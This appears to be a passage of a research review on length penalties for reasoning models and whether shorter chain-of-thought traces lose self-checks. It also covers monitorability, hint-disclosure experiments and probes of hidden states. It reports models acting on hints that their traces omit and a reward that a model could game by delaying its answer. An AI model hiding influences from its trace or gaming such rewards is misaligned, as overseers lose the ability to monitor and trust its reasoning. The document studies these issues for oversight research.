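reward = 1 − α₁ · σ(z for reflection words) − α₂ · σ(z for length) for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one

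Each z compares the rollout with the right rollouts on the same question. The two weights always add up to 0.2, and the rollout's own word count determines the split:

| Reflection words in the rollout | Weight on reflection words (α₁) | Weight on length (α₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More than 80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Models write more reflection words on harder problems, so Yu, Gao and colleagues use the count of these words as a measure of complexity. They say the method permits more extensive reasoning on complex problems, but the formula penalizes length more when answers contain more reflection words. A right answer one standard deviation above its group's average word count loses an extra 0.012 in reward if all the answers have fewer than 40 reflection words, and 0.035 if they all have more than 80.

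The stated reason for penalizing answers with many reflection words more heavily is that, on AIME, wrong answers contain more of these words than right ones, and accuracy falls as the count rises. But difficult problems would produce this pattern even if reflection helped on all of them, because models both reflect more and make more mistakes on difficult problems.

The count also treats corrective and confirmatory checks alike. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, "wait" introduces the recomputation that fixes an error, and "double-check" introduces a test that finds no error. The count also includes "alternatively", which introduces a change of method. If the model had made the correction by writing only "3 × 34 = 102, which is over 100", without "wait", it would not have added to the count.

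Even so, over five sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 53.1% shorter and its average accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 35.0% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The tests limited responses to 16,000 tokens, and the smaller model had averaged over 12,000 on AIME before training, so some of its gain there probably comes from finishing within the limit. The limit can't explain its rise from 78.5% to 87.3% on GSM8K, where its original responses averaged only about 1,000 tokens.

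The varying weights contributed little to this. With both weights fixed at 0.1, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and responses became 47.5% shorter. With no reflection term and a length weight of 0.05, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points and responses became 58.1% shorter. This suggests that penalizing reflection words does less damage than penalizing length alone. But nothing obvious in the formula explains why a weaker length penalty should shorten responses more, so the comparison needs repeating.

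Yu, Gao and colleagues also show one problem on which the 7-billion-parameter model's response shrank from 9,713 tokens with 115 reflection words to 1,479 tokens with 8. The original model reached the right answer, made a mistake while trying a second method, and then spent thousands of tokens deciding between the two results. The trained model reached the answer and briefly double-checked it. In this case the method removed a harmful check and kept a brief one, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

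### Charging for steps that make no progress

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score the content of a trace instead of its vocabulary. Their method, SWAP, works as follows:

1. It divides each trace into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
2. After each step, it measures the probability that the model would now give the known right answer.
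3. It rewards a step for raising the logarithm of that probability above its previous best.
4. If a response is longer than the median right response in its group, it calculates a total penalty equal to the excess length divided by the median.
5. It divides that penalty among the steps, giving the largest shares to those that raised the probability least.

A step's share of the penalty is proportional to e^(−gain ÷ τ), where the gain is the change in log-probability during that step and τ controls how unequal the shares are. The step's reward is its new progress minus this share. SWAP adds these step rewards to the usual outcome reward only when the answer is correct.

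The counting problem, whose answer is 53, shows how this treats a check. Suppose the model sets up the problem, drafts an answer, and checks it, each in one step. The draft is 53 in one trace and 52 in the other, where the check corrects it. The probabilities below are invented, τ is 1, and the total penalty is 0.5.

| | Draft is 53 | Draft is 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 53 before any reasoning | 5% | 5% |
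| After the set-up | 20% | 20% |
| After the draft | 80% | 10% |
| After the check | 90% | 90% |
| Progress credited to the check | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| Check's share of the penalty | 64% | 5% |
| Reward for the check | −0.20 | +1.48 |

SWAP therefore rewards the corrective check and penalizes the confirmatory one, even if both use the same method. In the trace with the wrong draft, most of the penalty falls on the step that made the mistake. Each token's advantage includes the rewards of later steps, so the tokens before a successful correction also get credit for it.

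On five sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response became 64.3% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 50.8% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.6 points. The variants of the smaller model show where these gains came from:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.7% | 9,775 |
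| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Outcome and progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Both rewards, penalty divided evenly among steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The outcome and progress rewards together produced 4.8 of the 5.7 points without any length penalty. Dividing the penalty selectively saved another 1,190 tokens, or 25%, without changing average accuracy. This is the cleanest evidence among these methods that choosing what to penalize helps, because the comparison changes only how the penalty is divided.

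When Li, Li and colleagues increased the weight on step rewards beyond about 0.4, accuracy on AIME fell sharply, which they attribute to the loss of essential steps. Accuracy on MATH500 also fell, from 86.5% to 83.6%, with steps of 150 tokens instead of 350. With 350-token steps, however, a short recheck usually shares a step, and therefore a score, with other text.

### Charging for what follows the first right answer

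The text after a right answer is an obvious target for removal. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* describes training Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for correctness and format, and counting checking words before and after the first right answer. Checking words after that answer became more common during training. The paper treats them as possible overthinking but notes that checking words before the answer may reflect useful checks.

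*Correct, Concise and Complete* turns this division into a reward. Leaving aside the part for correct formatting, it is:

reward = 1 − (tokens after the first right answer ÷ all tokens) for a right final answer, and 0 for a wrong one

A program finds the first right answer in a response by matching the text against the known answer. The reward for a right response therefore equals Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency. Their 901-token response to 2 + 3 would receive a reward of 0.043, barely more than a wrong answer would.

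The rule doesn't penalize self-correction. If the model writes 52, finds its mistake and then writes 53, the check comes before the first right answer. The rule also doesn't penalize any check the model makes before it states the answer. A model could exploit this by delaying the answer, since adding text before it raises the reward. In practice the responses became shorter, so this didn't become the dominant effect.

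Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate short examples. One version of this training used the shortest correct response from eight attempts at each problem, and the other used traces with the closing summary removed. The second version shortened average responses across seven sets of tasks by 28% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Qwen3-32B. Their accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points, respectively, according to the paper's abstract, or by 1.2 and 2.6 according to its results table. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model wrote 26% less with no loss of accuracy.

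On AIME, the trained Qwen3-8B was more accurate than the original model stopped at its first right answer, and its responses were shorter. Training must therefore also have cut text before the first right answer, even though the penalty applies only to text after it. Some of the earlier text that was cut may have been checking.

Jiang and colleagues' method, DECS, divides the trace in a similar way. They call everything up to the first right answer the necessary reasoning prefix. They argue that when every rollout is right, a length penalty on the whole response discourages useful text in long responses and encourages any redundant text just after the answer in short ones, so the model never learns to stop at the answer.

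DECS tries to correct both mistakes:

1. It divides each right trace into chunks at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively".
2. A detector with 1.5 billion parameters reads each chunk together with the question and the known answer, and decides whether the chunk contains that answer. The first "yes" marks the end of the necessary prefix.
3. Tokens in the prefix and in the final response to the user receive the highest reward, and reasoning tokens after the prefix receive less.
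4. Training compares each token's reward with the rewards at the same position in the other rollouts.

Jiang and colleagues trained the detector to imitate judgments by a 72-billion-parameter model on 5,000 traces. In their slides, prefix tokens receive a reward of 1.1, and redundant tokens receive 1 minus a length penalty. *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, uses a different form of the penalty for the same purpose.

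A redundant token can receive a positive advantage when some rollouts are wrong, because every token in a wrong rollout gets a reward of 0, which lowers the group average. This contradicts the first version's claim that redundant tokens consistently receive negative advantages. Suppose a redundant token gets 0.9, and the other right rollouts in a group of 16 get 1.1 at that position. If two rollouts are wrong, the average is 0.95 and training discourages the token. If four are wrong, the average is about 0.81 and training encourages it. The penalty therefore discourages redundant tokens mainly on questions that the model nearly always gets right, which protects checks on questions it often gets wrong.

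DECS also controls how many easy questions each training batch contains. It starts with fewer because early traces contain a lot of text after the answer, and penalizing all of it at once could suppress exploration. It adds more as the prefix makes up a larger share of the trace. In the researchers' tests, removing this schedule lowered accuracy by 1.47 points, and removing the separate token rewards lengthened the average response by 1,111 tokens. The full method cut reasoning tokens by more than 50% on seven sets of problems and maintained or improved accuracy.

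*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) combines this division with a word count like ARLCP's. It reduces the advantage of tokens after the first right answer according to how many reflection words and new lines of reasoning they contain.

All these methods can wrongly mark a lucky guess as the end of the necessary reasoning. If a model writes "maybe it's 53" and then works the problem out properly, a program searching for 53 may count the whole solution as redundant.

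### The model doesn't have the answer key

SWAP, DECS and *Correct, Concise and Complete* all use the known answer to decide which text was unnecessary. A model deciding whether to check its draft doesn't have that answer. ARLCP avoids this problem only because it doesn't distinguish useful checks from redundant ones.

Suppose a model scored with the reward from *Correct, Concise and Complete* has written 3,000 tokens to reach a draft. It can submit the draft or use 1,000 more tokens on a check that corrects any error and never makes a right answer wrong.

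| | Reward for submitting | Reward for checking first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | 1 | 0.75 |
| First answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

With both drafts labeled, the best choice is obvious. The model should submit the first and check the second. But if the two drafts look the same to the model, it has to treat them the same way. Let p again be the chance that the draft is wrong. Checking earns more on average if

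p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.25

which is true when p is above 20%. If the check repairs only half of the errors, p has to be above 33%. In the same example, Arora and Zanette's penalty at its strongest setting of α = 0.4 put these thresholds at 10.4% and 18.9%. The selective rule therefore discourages this check more strongly than the blunt one. It never charges for a correction, but it charges so much for a confirmation that the check pays only when the draft is fairly likely to be wrong.

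Suppose 15% of drafts are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Training then favors submitting every draft unchecked, and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. Now suppose 30% of drafts show some sign of trouble, such as a fraction where the problem seems to require a whole number. If 43% of those drafts are wrong, compared with 3% of the others, the overall error rate is still about 15%. But training now favors checking the suspicious drafts and submitting the rest unchecked. The model drops 70% of its checks, and its accuracy is still about 98%.

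The reward and the answer key are the same in both cases. The method succeeds in the second case because the model can distinguish some wrong drafts from right ones. SWAP depends on the same ability. Its check earned −0.20 after a right draft and +1.48 after a wrong one, and a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of draft can learn only from the average.

Using the answer key in training doesn't make selective checking impossible. Every outcome reward uses the known answer, and nobody considers this a flaw. Over many problems, such rewards can teach a model which signs of trouble deserve a check. These signs do exist, since Long and colleagues could predict many unnecessary rechecks from the text just before them. But labels assigned in hindsight count a check as avoidable whenever it finds nothing, and how selective the trained model can be depends on how well it recognizes its own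 likely mistakes. A model that learned its warning signs on competition mathematics may also miss the different ones in a contract or a program.

These rules are hard to apply outside mathematics. *Correct, Concise and Complete* acknowledges that its reward needs a right answer to appear in the trace, so it can't be used for most open-ended work.

### Which papers measured the checks

A selective method should keep the checks that fix errors, so the most relevant figure is how often a model corrects a wrong draft before and after training. The studies of all four methods measured accuracy and length, but none reports that figure.

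| Method | What it charges for | Other evidence about the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ARLCP | Reflection words and length | Number of reflection words |
| SWAP | Steps that add little progress | Distribution of progress per step |
| DECS | Reasoning after the first right answer | Share of the trace before that answer, and success over repeated attempts |
| *Correct, Concise and Complete* | Text after the first right answer | Number of times a trace contains the right answer |

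Some of this evidence is encouraging. After SWAP training, more of the model's steps made the right answer more likely, as one would expect if it had kept its corrective checks. But ordinary steps also make the right answer more likely, so the model could produce the same result by deriving more and checking less. DECS preserved the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in up to 128 attempts, which suggests that the model didn't lose whole approaches. But that share is a poor guide to performance on a single attempt, where a missed check can leave the answer wrong.

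*Correct, Concise and Complete* comes closest to examining the checks. Its trained models stated the right answer fewer times per trace, a measure the paper calls a coarse proxy. In one AIME problem about a lottery, the original Qwen3-8B verified its right answer seven more times, while one trained version did so two or three times and the other not at all. One of the original model's checks used a different method, which the paper describes as a form of sanity checking. It reports that the trained model makes fewer checks of this kind and says this may affect performance. Such checks are probably among the more valuable ones, because a new method is less likely to repeat the original mistake.

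Stable accuracy is only indirect evidence that training kept the useful checks, because better first answers can make up for lost ones. SWAP's outcome and progress rewards together added nearly five points without a length penalty, and a gain that large could offset a substantial loss from removing useful checks.

A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could collect traces in which the original model's first answer was wrong, give both the original and the trained model the text up to and including that answer, and count how often each model goes on to reach the correct answer. Repeating this with traces in which the first answer was correct would show how much unnecessary checking the training had removed. A successful method would greatly reduce checking after correct answers without changing how often the model fixes wrong ones.

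### Training the check itself

If selective checking depends on recognizing likely mistakes, developers can also train that ability directly. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, did this with tiny models of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The models multiplied whole numbers and solved Sudoku puzzles without using natural language. After each step, the model labeled the step right or wrong. It discarded any step it labeled wrong and tried again from the same point, so later reasoning did not use the rejected step.

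To teach this, the researchers had the models attempt problems, used an expert checker to label each step, and trained the models to predict the labels. The labels came from outside the models, as they do in SWAP and DECS, but here the models learned to predict them from information they would still have after training. The other methods reward or penalize a model's decision to check, and the model has to learn for itself when a draft is likely to be wrong.

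The team measured how often a checker accepts a wrong step and how often it rejects a right one. They prove that, in a simplified model with unlimited retries, checking improves accuracy whenever these two error rates add up to less than 100%. Random guessing gives a total of exactly 100%, so even a weak checker helps if it does better than chance.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. Without checks, it solves the problem 35% of the time. Now suppose it checks each step and retries those it rejects. If it wrongly accepts 30% of bad steps and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, about 96% of the steps it keeps are right, and it solves the problem about 70% of the time. This takes an average of about 12 tries across all ten steps. If it instead rejects half of its good steps, it still solves the problem 52% of the time, but needs about 21 tries.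 A checker that raises too many false alarms can therefore improve accuracy while wasting a lot of compute.

The proof assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Yu, Xia and colleagues point out that a rejection may mean the model doesn't understand the problem, in which case the checker has to be better. In their experiments, checking generally improved accuracy on the harder problems, provided the model didn't reject too many correct steps. It helped the smallest model only a little on multiplication, where false alarms were common, and not at all on hard Sudoku puzzles.

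Learning to check also improved the models' first attempts. The 1- and 4-million-parameter models became much better at multiplication after learning to label steps, even when the researchers switched the checks off in testing. Training a model to recognize errors could therefore reduce its need for written checks while preserving its ability to make them. It is unknown whether this carries over to large language models, and reliable labels for each step are much harder to get in ordinary language than in Sudoku.

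The team then trained the models further with an outcome reward and no length penalty. Accuracy rose on problems like those in training but barely changed on harder ones. The models rejected fewer right steps, but they also accepted more wrong ones. The researchers conclude that training had mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other without making the models better at checking. They attribute this to the limited number of attempts in training, because rejecting a right step used up attempts that the model needed to finish the problem. So a compute limit can make a model less critical of its own work even when the reward doesn't penalize checking.

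## If the written check is gone, is the checking gone too?

Three models trained to be brief wrote 53 to 85% less verification than the original model. They may have stopped making the missing checks, or they may still make some of them without writing them down. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the model wrote 34, recomputed it and changed it to 33. Suppose one of the brief models writes 33 straight away and goes on to the right answer, 53. Its trace would be the same whether it checked the value internally or got 33 at the first attempt and checked nothing.

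Unless its first attempts have improved enough to compensate, a model that has stopped checking will be much less reliable than one that still checks silently, because it will submit mistakes that the other would catch. If the model does still check silently, the shorter trace only saves tokens.

Someone who reads traces to see what the model verified loses that record whether or not the model still checks. In an earlier example, a draft had a 10% chance of being wrong, and passing a check that catches 60% of errors lowered this to about 4%. A reader who sees the check in the trace can assume 4%, but a reader who doesn't see it can't tell whether to assume 4% or 10%, even if the model is as accurate as before.

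Silent checking is more plausible for short checks than for long ones. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token. Noticing that 102 is more than 100 probably fits within that limit. Recounting the numbers from 1 to 100 in runs of 15 probably doesn't, because the model has to get 48 from the first 90 numbers before it can add the last five. Dropping the longest checks saves the most tokens, but those checks are also the hardest to do without writing.

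### Hints that change the answer

Most of the evidence on what short traces leave out comes from experiments with hints. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

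In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI list length penalties among several reasons why reasoning traces may become less monitorable over time. They define monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict a specified property of a model's behavior from its output. In their tests, longer traces were generally easier to monitor, but the tests compared effort settings, so they don't show what length training does.

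The two researchers who gave Qwen3-4B the spelling and refactoring tests studied length training and found the opposite of what Guan and colleagues expected. They added hints to 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and looked only at answers that switched to the hinted option. Disclosure of the hint rose with stronger length penalties and more training steps. It also rose in an 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

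A change in the mix of trace lengths could account for part of that rise. If the model already disclosed hints more often in traces of some lengths, writing more traces of those lengths would raise its disclosure rate without any other change. The researchers calculated that this could account for at most about 41% of the rise in their most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B. The rest came from more frequent disclosure in traces of the same length, and they found no convincing explanation for it.

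They also asked the models afterward whether the hint had been a significant input. In a second version, they asked whether the model could confirm that it had not relied on the hint. Using both wordings guards against a tendency to say yes. When the original trace mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the other model to acknowledge the hint's influence, even when both read the same trace.

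### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Arora and Zanette had earlier reported that their length penalty reduced disclosure, which they measured by searching the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". In the later study, a language model instead judged whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. If the reasoning model noted the professor's view and then wrote that it would reason independently, the word search counted the trace as disclosure, but the language-model judge did not.

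The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times before training and 100 times after. Before training, 70 traces mention the hint, and 20 of those give it as a reason. After training, 50 mention it, and 30 of those give it as a reason. Disclosure falls from 70% to 50% if we count every mention, but rises from 20% to 30% if we count only the traces that give the hint as a reason.

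Something similar happened with Arora and Zanette's own models. When the two researchers counted mentions, their results matched the earlier ones within the margin of error for all but one version. When they instead counted stated dependence, disclosure in the same models rose as the length penalty increased. The choice of measure therefore explains most of the disagreement.

Disclosure rates were also quite different depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt, and the researchers had to try several positions to reproduce the earlier figures. They used the middle for their main tests because it is more common in other work and made the models switch answers most often. Differences between two papers' results can therefore reflect where the hint was placed as well as how the models were trained.

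The training data could matter too. The two researchers trained only on mathematics problems without hints, so the length penalty never applied to a sentence about a hint, and any change in disclosure was a side effect. If the training prompts contain hints, a sentence acknowledging one adds tokens without making the answer more likely to be correct, so the penalty directly discourages it.

All these disclosure rates also cover only answers that switched when a hint was added. If training changes which questions a hint can sway, the rate can change even if the model's habit of disclosing hints does not.

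### Three methods compared on the same models

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the length rewards described earlier: a fixed token cap like Hou and colleagues', Aggarwal and Welleck's exact target, and Kimi k1.5's comparison within the group. The team trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models trained with an exact target at three budgets, which made 15 settings in all.

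To test monitorability, they added information about what a user wanted to hear, or added a sentence to a medical question saying that most colleagues favored a particular wrong option. A monitor that saw only the trace had to detect whether the addition had influenced the model. The score, adapted from Guan and colleagues, multiplies the share of real influences the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly clears. Random guessing scores 0.25.

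Monitorability mostly survived. The trained models acknowledged the influence about as often as the originals, and the score fell only under very heavy compression. How far it fell depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's, not on their absolute length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that acknowledging a user's suggestion may take a single sentence, while explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A trace can therefore become much shorter and still include the acknowledgement.

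Heavy compression doesn't always reduce disclosure, though. The two researchers who worked with hints found that disclosure rose even though they compressed Qwen3-4B's output to as little as about 15% of its original length.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured something closer to what a reader wants from a trace, which they call faithfulness. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question, once without the trace and once with it:

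faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the trace raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 33%.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In the worst cases, a length target shortened the traces of Olmo3-7B-Think by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

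Most of the loss in faithfulness came from inconsistent answers rather than from the text of the traces. When a model answers the same question differently on different attempts, its answer is hard to predict from any trace. Across the settings, changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in trace length (0.46).

A trace can still look informative after the model's answers have become less consistent. On a set of diabetes records, the original Olmo model relied on the patient's glucose level, named it as the deciding factor, and gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time. After training with a target, and with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it did so 83.5% of the time. In its traces, the model still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed from it. The model may have stopped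 comparing its answer with the factor it had just named. This is only a guess, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't label checks, and other damage from training could also make answers less consistent.

### Disclosure is not verification

These experiments measure whether a trace reveals an influence on the answer or helps an observer predict other answers, not whether the model checks its work. A model could disclose every hint without checking anything, or do the reverse and recompute every sum without mentioning the professor.

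The hint experiments show that a model can act on something its trace never mentions. But they are weak evidence that a model still does a check it doesn't write down, because a hint is already in the prompt and the model can act on it without working anything out. Many checks, by contrast, need intermediate results that the model has to store somewhere, usually in the trace.

The two researchers did find one link with self-correction. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained without a penalty, traces that used "wait" more often per token were more likely to disclose the hint than other traces of the same length. They speculate that the model was going back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one, and cited the hint to settle the matter. If so, "wait" marked indecision that ended in the wrong answer.

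### Reading correctness from inside the model

A more direct approach is to look for signs of checking in the model's internal activity. At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states and uses them to produce the next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from these hidden states.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. They collected traces from six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and cut each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". Another language model found the answer in each chunk and labelled it right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. The probe then predicted this label from the hidden state at the end of the chunk. A linear probe, the simplest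 kind, was often good enough.

They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model, probes scored 0.82 on primary-school problems, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.80 on AIME. The ratings were also close to true probabilities on the first two sets. For example, about 80% of the answers that the MATH probe rated 80% likely to be right were right.

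The signal was weaker outside mathematics. A probe trained and tested on logic puzzles scored 0.67, while the MATH probe scored 0.63 on those puzzles and the one trained on primary-school problems scored 0.56, little better than guessing. On AIME, the MATH probe still ranked answers fairly well (0.76), but its ratings were off by 28 percentage points on average. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a probe trained on school mathematics to check work on a contract.

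Zhang and colleagues also probed the hidden states before the model had finished writing the answer. On MATH, the probe was 79% accurate at the end of a chunk, about 69% halfway through and about 65% a tenth of the way in. They conclude that the hidden states carry information about an answer the model has not yet written. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers in this set were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The probe scores above are better evidence, since always predicting "right" would score only 0.5.

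An early signal also doesn't have to come from a check. A model's hidden states may reflect how easy the question looks, and answers to easy questions are usually right. The hidden states may also reflect an earlier answer in the same trace. Kang and colleagues found that later answers mostly repeat earlier ones, so recognizing that the last answer was right would help a lot in predicting whether the next one will be.

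Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models use it poorly. When they stopped the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2% instead of 88.6%. With a threshold of 90%, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and still scored 88.6%. Without early stopping, the model kept rechecking answers even when its hidden states already indicated that they were probably right.

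That is encouraging for length training, which might teach a model to stop when this signal is strong and keep checking when it is weak. The shorter trace would then leave out mostly redundant checks. But length training might equally teach the model to stop regardless of the signal. Zhang and colleagues probed models as released and didn't study the effect of a length penalty, so their results don't show which of these happens. A researcher could test this by probing a length-trained model's drafts. If the model had learned to use the signal, the drafts it submitted unchecked would get high ratings from the probe, and those it went on to check would get low ones.

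### How to find a silent check

A researcher could distinguish a missing check from a silent one by planting an error for the model to catch. In the counting problem, the researcher changes the 33 in a trace to 34 and lets the model continue. If the model carries the error forward, it answers 52. If it writes a recomputation and answers 53, it has made an ordinary self-check. If it answers 53 without comment, it has either corrected the error silently or ignored the planted figure and worked from the question again, which protects the answer just as well.

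Running this test on a model before and after length training would show whether it still checks its work when it no longer writes the checks down. If silent corrections increased as written ones declined, the model would still be checking, whereas more answers of 52 would mean that the checking had been lost.

Some problems make a check necessary without any tampering. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives two candidates, 3 and −2, but −2 fails in the original equation. A model that writes down both and answers only 3 must have rejected −2 somehow, whether or not the trace contains the reason. In their process evaluations, Guan and colleagues similarly choose mathematics and physics problems with only a few valid routes to the answer, then test whether a monitor can find one of those routes in the trace. The same design would work for finding necessary checks.

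A developer who only needs to know afterward what a model verified has cheaper options. Guan and colleagues found that asking the model a follow-up question, and giving the monitor the reasoning it then wrote, substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests. But a model that is asked whether it tested a result may test it then for the first time, which makes the answer more reliable but gives little evidence of what the model did before. External checks avoid this problem. When an agent runs a program's tests, the log records the call and its result, so the operator can count the tests even if the model's trace never mentions them.
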